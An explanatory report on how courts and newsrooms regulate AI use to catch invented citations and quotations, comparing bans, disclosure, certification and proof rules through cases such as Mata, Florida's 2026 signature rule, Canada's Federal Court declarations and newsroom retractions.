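Courts and newsrooms can't repair the AI tools that lawyers, clerks and reporters use, but they can set rules for what those people must do before they file or publish a text. They have adopted four kinds. A ban forbids AI for a particular task. A disclosure rule requires people to say that they used AI. A certification rule requires someone to vouch for the sources, usually by signing. A proof rule requires evidence that someone checked the sources, such as a printed copy of each cited case.

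| Rule | Error it could stop | How an error can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Any error that AI would have introduced | Someone uses AI anyway, and nobody is looking for its mistakes |
| Disclosure | An invented source that an opponent or editor looks up because of the warning | The writer stays silent, or doesn't know that AI produced the words |
| Certification | An invented source that the signer would find by looking | The signer signs without looking |
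| Proof of the check | An invented case, because there is no copy to print | The text misdescribes a real case, or makes a false claim without citing anything |

A rule that requires writers to prove their sources exist works only if they can't produce the proof with the same AI tool they used to write. When Judge Castel ordered copies of the decisions cited in *Mata*, the lawyers filed opinions that ChatGPT had written. Judge Wingate's rule avoids this problem because it requires his staff to print each case from Westlaw.

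### Unpublished guidance for federal judges

The US federal judiciary sent interim guidance on AI to all its judges and staff on 31 July 2025, eight days after Neals and Wingate withdrew their flawed orders and the day before Wingate refused to explain his. The timing may be a coincidence, since the task force that wrote the guidance was formed earlier that year.

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described the guidance in a letter to Senator Grassley. It advises judges and staff to verify everything AI produces, to use extreme caution on new legal questions and not to let AI decide cases. It reminds them that they are accountable for any work they do with AI, but recommends only that they consider whether to disclose that they used it. The letter calls all this "suggestions". Like a certification rule, the guidance asks people to check AI output, but it requires no signature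 and sets no penalty.

The judiciary had not replaced the guidance by September 2026. InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters report, says the 24-member task force had made 30 recommendations, including the 2025 guidance, and expected to make more within a year. Formal rules may take longer. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that the effort to write them has run into concerns about the burden on lawyers and disagreement about how to define AI, and that officials are moving closer to shelving it.

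The judiciary has never published the guidance either, so a litigant who suspects AI errors in an order can't check the judge's conduct against the full text. The judges of England and Wales have a public *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that covers how they use AI and what safeguards apply.

Without binding national rules, practice varies between courthouses. Judge Xavier Rodriguez of Texas told Law360 that each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own AI policy (*As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags*, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of a random sample of federal judges. Roughly a third allowed AI in their chambers and nearly a quarter had no official policy, according to Thomsen in *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds*. About 61%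 said nobody had offered them AI training or they didn't know whether anyone had. Most of those offered training attended.

California required any state court that did not ban generative AI to adopt a policy on it by 15 December 2025. *Rule and Standard for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Court-Related Work* (Hill, 2025) presents this rule, which covers court staff, and judges when they are not deciding cases. A separate standard covers judges' use of AI in work that is part of deciding cases.

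### Florida's promise that the cases exist

In early 2026, several of Florida's judicial circuits required people to disclose AI use in their filings and certify that the contents were accurate, but the requirements varied. On 28 May, the Supreme Court of Florida replaced them with one sentence in the statewide rule on signatures (*In re Amendments* (2026), No. SC2026-0673). Since 15 June, anyone who signs a court filing, including people who represent themselves, promises that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". If the promise proves false, a judge can impose penalties ranging from a reprimand to dismissal of the case, after giving the signer a chance to respond.

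A lawyer who cites a fake case breaks the Florida rule even if the lawyer honestly believed the case was real. Elsewhere in the rule, signers promise that they have good grounds for a document only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief", but the promise about authorities has no such qualification. This is stricter than in New York's federal courts, where a judge who raises the matter must find bad faith. Florida judges can still be lenient with an honest mistake, because the penalties are optional.

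The rule also doesn't mention AI, so a judge doesn't have to establish where a fake case came from. That would have been useful in the Nebraska appeal, where the lawyer denied that anyone had used AI.

It is less clear whether the rule covers a real case that a brief misstates. A wrong page number is plainly an inaccurate citation. But if a lawyer gives the right name and page and then reports the losing side's argument as the ruling, a judge could decide either way on whether the case was "accurately cited". The answer could matter a great deal, since the Fifth Circuit has described false statements of law as a growing part of the problem.

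A lawyer can also sign a filing without checking it. Peter LoDuca signed the *Mata* filing under a federal rule that already required a reasonable inquiry, but he looked up none of the cases. Florida's new sentence may remind some people to check, and it makes punishing them simpler when they don't, but it doesn't require them to show that they checked.

New York's new Part 161 similarly requires lawyers and parties who plan to use AI to understand its limitations and make sure that their filings contain no fictitious authorities, according to NY Daily Record (2026). The Fifth Circuit considered its own AI rule but dropped it in June 2024, UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) reports. It still fined Heather Hersh in *Fletcher v. Experian* two years later, which suggests that courts can punish invented citations without a special rule.

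Besides adding a promise, Florida's Supreme Court issued a companion order that barred lower courts from requiring disclosure of AI use. Opposing parties therefore lose a possible warning that a brief needs extra checking. Canada has tried such a warning nationally, but opposing parties there have rarely received one.

### Canada's missing declarations

Since late 2023, Canada's Federal Court, which hears mostly immigration cases, has required lawyers and litigants who submit AI-generated content to say so in a signed declaration. Mondaq's *Updated Federal Court Notice on the Use of AI Generated Content* explains that the duty doesn't cover dictation software, document-editing software or AI that only makes suggestions.

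In *CJ Crampton says Federal Court ‘won’t hesitate’ to impose costs on lawyers* (Schmitz, 2025), Paul Crampton, then the court's chief justice, explained that declarations are meant to prompt the other side to check citations and evidence more closely than it otherwise might. A declaration is therefore meant to help people detect errors, and it prevents them only if having to make one leads the writer to take more care.

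In 2024 the court received almost 28,000 filings. "Only three or four" declared AI use, Crampton said in a podcast covered by National Magazine's *‘If you're going to be using AI, we want to know’*. The compliance rate is unknown because nobody knows how many of the filings contained AI-generated text. But Crampton said that when speakers at legal conferences ask who uses AI, more than half the room raise their hands. If even 1% of the filings had contained AI-generated text, there should have been about 280 declarations.

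Crampton thought lawyers might be unaware of the notice or might be ignoring it. They also have little reason to comply, because declaring AI use encourages the opponent to check the brief line by line, while staying silent is risky only if somebody finds a mistake. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), a study of disclosure in academic publishing, adds that writers worry about how their use of AI will look, and that publishers treat the disclosure as simple paperwork when it is actually difficult to write.

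The first lawyer whom the court ordered to pay costs personally over this rule paid $100. He had not filed the declaration that should have disclosed his use of AI, and the problem surfaced after the judge looked for several of the cases he cited and could not find them. According to Bennett Jones' *Update Requirements and Guidelines From Canadian Regulators*, the lawyer revealed that he had used Visto.ai, a research tool designed for Canadian immigration lawyers, only after the judge had told him more than once to supply copies of the cases. Two of them did not exist, and he had cited a real one for something it did not support.

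By October 2025 declarations were still rare. Crampton warned that the court would raise the penalties and might start contempt proceedings.

### Newsroom rules and outside writers

Most news outlets lacked clear AI policies in 2025, according to *Echoes of Automation* (2025). But several outlets that published errors had such policies, and their experience shows where the rules fail.

Ars Technica had a written policy requiring clear labels on AI-generated material when it published the invented Shambaugh quotations, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*. But a labelling rule can't help a writer who has mistaken AI text for a source. Benj Edwards thought the quotations were Shambaugh's own words, so he would have seen nothing to label. The New York Times reporter who believed she had a transcript of Poilievre's speech was in the same position.

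Ken Fisher stated a more useful standard in his note after the retraction, as quoted by 404 Media: "Direct quotations must always reflect what a source actually said". A reporter can apply this standard by comparing the quotation with the blog post, without knowing which tool produced the sentence. An editor can easily enforce it by asking for the recording or the link.

The Sun-Times had relied on King Features, and Marco Buscaglia broke that company's ban on AI. The newspaper's own AI policy was still a draft. According to Ragan, it has since adopted three conditions for licensed content. The content must be labeled with its source, it must not look like the newsroom's own work, and a new Standards team must review it with newsroom editors.

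Labelling the source would have been fairer to readers, but they would still have received a list of fake novels. The review could have stopped the list if somebody had spent a few minutes looking up the titles. Reading it for style and tone probably wouldn't have been enough, because the descriptions were plausible. A proper review also reduces the savings the newspaper hoped to make by buying the supplement.

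Newsrooms have to make sure outside contributors know their AI rules. Tobitt (2026) reports in *AI journalism mistakes* that Crikey, an Australian news site, took down a series of articles because a writer had broken its strict policy by using ChatGPT in editing. Cath Ellis said she had not known about the Sydney Morning Herald rule she broke. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* proposes that contributors submit a statement about their AI use with each article. The study found that AI use in opinion pieces at leading national papers grew from zero in 2022 to 3–4% in 2025.

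A statement of this kind would have told Ellis about the rule in time. It would do little to stop someone like Margaux Blanchard, who was already lying about her name. Undark's editor has seen no difference from requiring contributors to tick a box. The statement does give an editor firmer grounds for removing an article later, because the writer can't claim not to have known the rule.

Newsroom AI policies can be weakly worded. A newsroom that adopts Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025) promises to "strive to verify" AI-generated material that readers see. The same passage allows a chatbot to publish unreviewed answers if it has safeguards and editors monitor it regularly. The newsroom would need to add rules on who checks quotations, what they check them against, and what happens if they can't find the source.

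### Banning AI or supervising its use

Neals put his ban in writing after his intern used ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reported that some judges and law professors thought a ban was the wrong response. "The best approach is to run towards technology, not away from it," said Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California who uses AI even for first drafts of orders.

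Her best argument is that students now come to work for judges having learned to write with AI, and may assume that it is acceptable. If a judge forbids it, some will use it anyway and hide it, as Neals's intern did, and the judge won't know which drafts need special care. David Kemp, who teaches AI tools at Rutgers Law School, would rather show students how to use AI and when not to.

Judge Rodriguez permits his staff to use AI under certain conditions. They must get his approval for any new tool, run AI work through Microsoft Word's editing features and analyse all AI-generated content through Westlaw or Lexis. He argues that AI would also benefit litigants, because courts are slow. After releasing 130 pages of findings that he had written in the usual way, he had an AI tool draft findings for the same case. He estimated that the parties could have had their answer in two months instead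 of ten.

That estimate comes from one case, which Rodriguez had already decided. He knew the record thoroughly when he read the AI draft, so he could spot a false statement far more easily than a judge who starts with the draft.

Neals did not comment to Bloomberg, and the article quotes nobody defending a ban. Crampton makes a stronger case for a ban than Neals's letter does. He points to public confidence, citing US Chief Justice John Roberts's view that people trust humans more than machines to make decisions. A losing litigant is entitled to a person's reasons, and checking the citations in a machine's draft doesn't provide them. The Federal Court of Canada's *Interim Principles and Guidelines on the Court's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accordingly rules out using AI to make judgments unless the court consults the public first.

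Crampton does not expect this to last, calling it "a dam that is eventually going to burst". His court has run trials in which AI and law clerks wrote memos on the same topics and judges tried to tell them apart. In almost a quarter of cases, the judges thought the AI memo was better, though that doesn't show that those memos were free of errors.

Supervision also takes time, which is a practical argument for a ban. A clerk who reads every case cited in an AI draft loses some of the time the draft saved, and if the clerk skips the reading, the errors stay in. This is a good reason not to use AI for drafts whose sources nobody has time to read. It is less persuasive for tasks such as building a chronology from the docket, which Rodriguez also uses AI for, because each entry refers to a document that staff already have.

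A judge who bans AI still needs the checks. Neals notes that even his chambers' citation-checking software has AI built in. A ban can reduce the number of AI errors in a draft, but someone has to look for those that remain. Goddard and Rodriguez therefore have the stronger argument on detection, while Crampton's point about who should decide cases doesn't depend on error rates.

Other courts disagree about whether to allow AI. UNC Law Library reports that Illinois's highest court expressly permits AI in court proceedings with safeguards. The chief justice of Texas has said his court will discuss a complete ban.

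### How carefully people check

Certification and supervised use both rely on people checking AI output, and many check only some of it. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify what a chatbot tells them, and 51% said they do so selectively. A quarter said they decide when to check by how much harm a mistake could do. These figures are self-reported, so the true ones are probably lower.

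It is sensible to decide what to check based on the stakes, but the person has to recognize which statements are risky. When participants in the study did not check, it usually seemed to be because they lacked knowledge of the subject. Steven Schwartz likewise lacked knowledge of federal law when he researched it for *Mata*.

Laboratory tests of checking under time pressure use much simpler tasks than checking a legal citation. In *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations* (2026), 40 volunteers had 15 seconds to find the one wrong word in a short description of a picture, with both on the screen. A lawyer checking a citation has to leave the brief, find the case and read it, and nothing in the brief shows that the citation is wrong. Results from quick visual tests are therefore a poor guide to how many fake cases a tired lawyer would catch.

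CNET's editors reviewed the same 77 AI-drafted stories twice, which allows a rough comparison from real work. They approved all of them before publication, then corrected 41 after Futurism's report. By the second review, the editors expected to find errors and had been publicly embarrassed by one. They may also have had more time. The comparison can't separate these causes, but it suggests that telling editors to review AI text achieves little if they expect the text to be right.

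A rule can try to make people stop and think before they accept an AI's answer, for example by having them write down their own answer first. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites research finding that such steps, called "cognitive forcing functions", can reduce overreliance on AI. Wingate's printing rule works a little like this, since a clerk can't attach a case without finding it. But a clerk can print a case without reading it. A stronger rule would make the clerk mark the passage that supports the draft, which would also catch many misstated cases.

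### Why the effect of a rule is hard to measure

People broke the rules at King Features, Ars Technica, Crikey and Neals's chambers, so a rule alone doesn't prevent every violation. These cases don't show how many errors the same rules prevented, because prevented errors leave no record.

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) comes closer to testing whether such rules work. He and Bu collected the AI policies of 5,114 journals and estimated how much AI-written text appeared in 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. About 70% of the journals had a policy, and AI use grew at about the same rate in journals with and without one.

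Nearly all of the policies allowed AI and asked only for disclosure. Only 27 journals banned it. AI use can keep growing even if everyone follows a disclosure rule, so the growth rates are weak evidence that the policies failed, as the paper's title suggests they did.

The disclosure figures are stronger evidence against the journals' AI policies. Of 75,172 papers published since 2023 whose full text He and Bu searched, 76 disclosed AI use. In early 2025, about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it. Two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use were in journals with AI policies, but about 70% of all the journals had such policies. If journals with and without policies publish similar numbers of papers on average, authors who faced a disclosure rule were no more likely to disclose AI use than authors who didn't.

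He and Bu acknowledge that they could not isolate the effect of a policy, because they did not know when each journal had adopted one and so could not compare the same journal before and after. Some policies may also have been too new to affect papers already in progress. The study measured AI use and disclosure, not false content, so it can't show whether any policy reduced invented references.

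Court figures can't show whether the rules work either. Charlotin's count of American cases rose from 37 in 2024 to 524 in 2025, according to Langham's *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (2026). Courts were adopting AI rules during that rise, and a new rule can itself raise the count by prompting judges to look for fakes. There is no official count to use instead. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts told Grassley that it does not systematically track judges' responses to suspected AI errors in filings.

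A certification rule deters careless signing only if signers expect a penalty, and Langham's figures suggest that penalties are less certain than the rules imply. Courts imposed fines or other payments in 97 of the 524 cases in 2025 (19%) and in 58 of the 668 cases in 2026 up to 27 July (9%). Some of the 2026 cases may still end in a penalty, and most involved people without lawyers, whom judges may treat more gently.

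Florida's rule is well suited to testing because it took effect across the state on a single day, 15 June 2026. Researchers could draw random samples of briefs from before and after that date, run the citations through a reference checker and have a person confirm every flag. They would also need samples from the same periods in a state that didn't change its rules, because AI tools were improving during those months. Florida circuits that already had their own AI orders would have to be analyzed separately, since the new rule replaced an existing requirement there.
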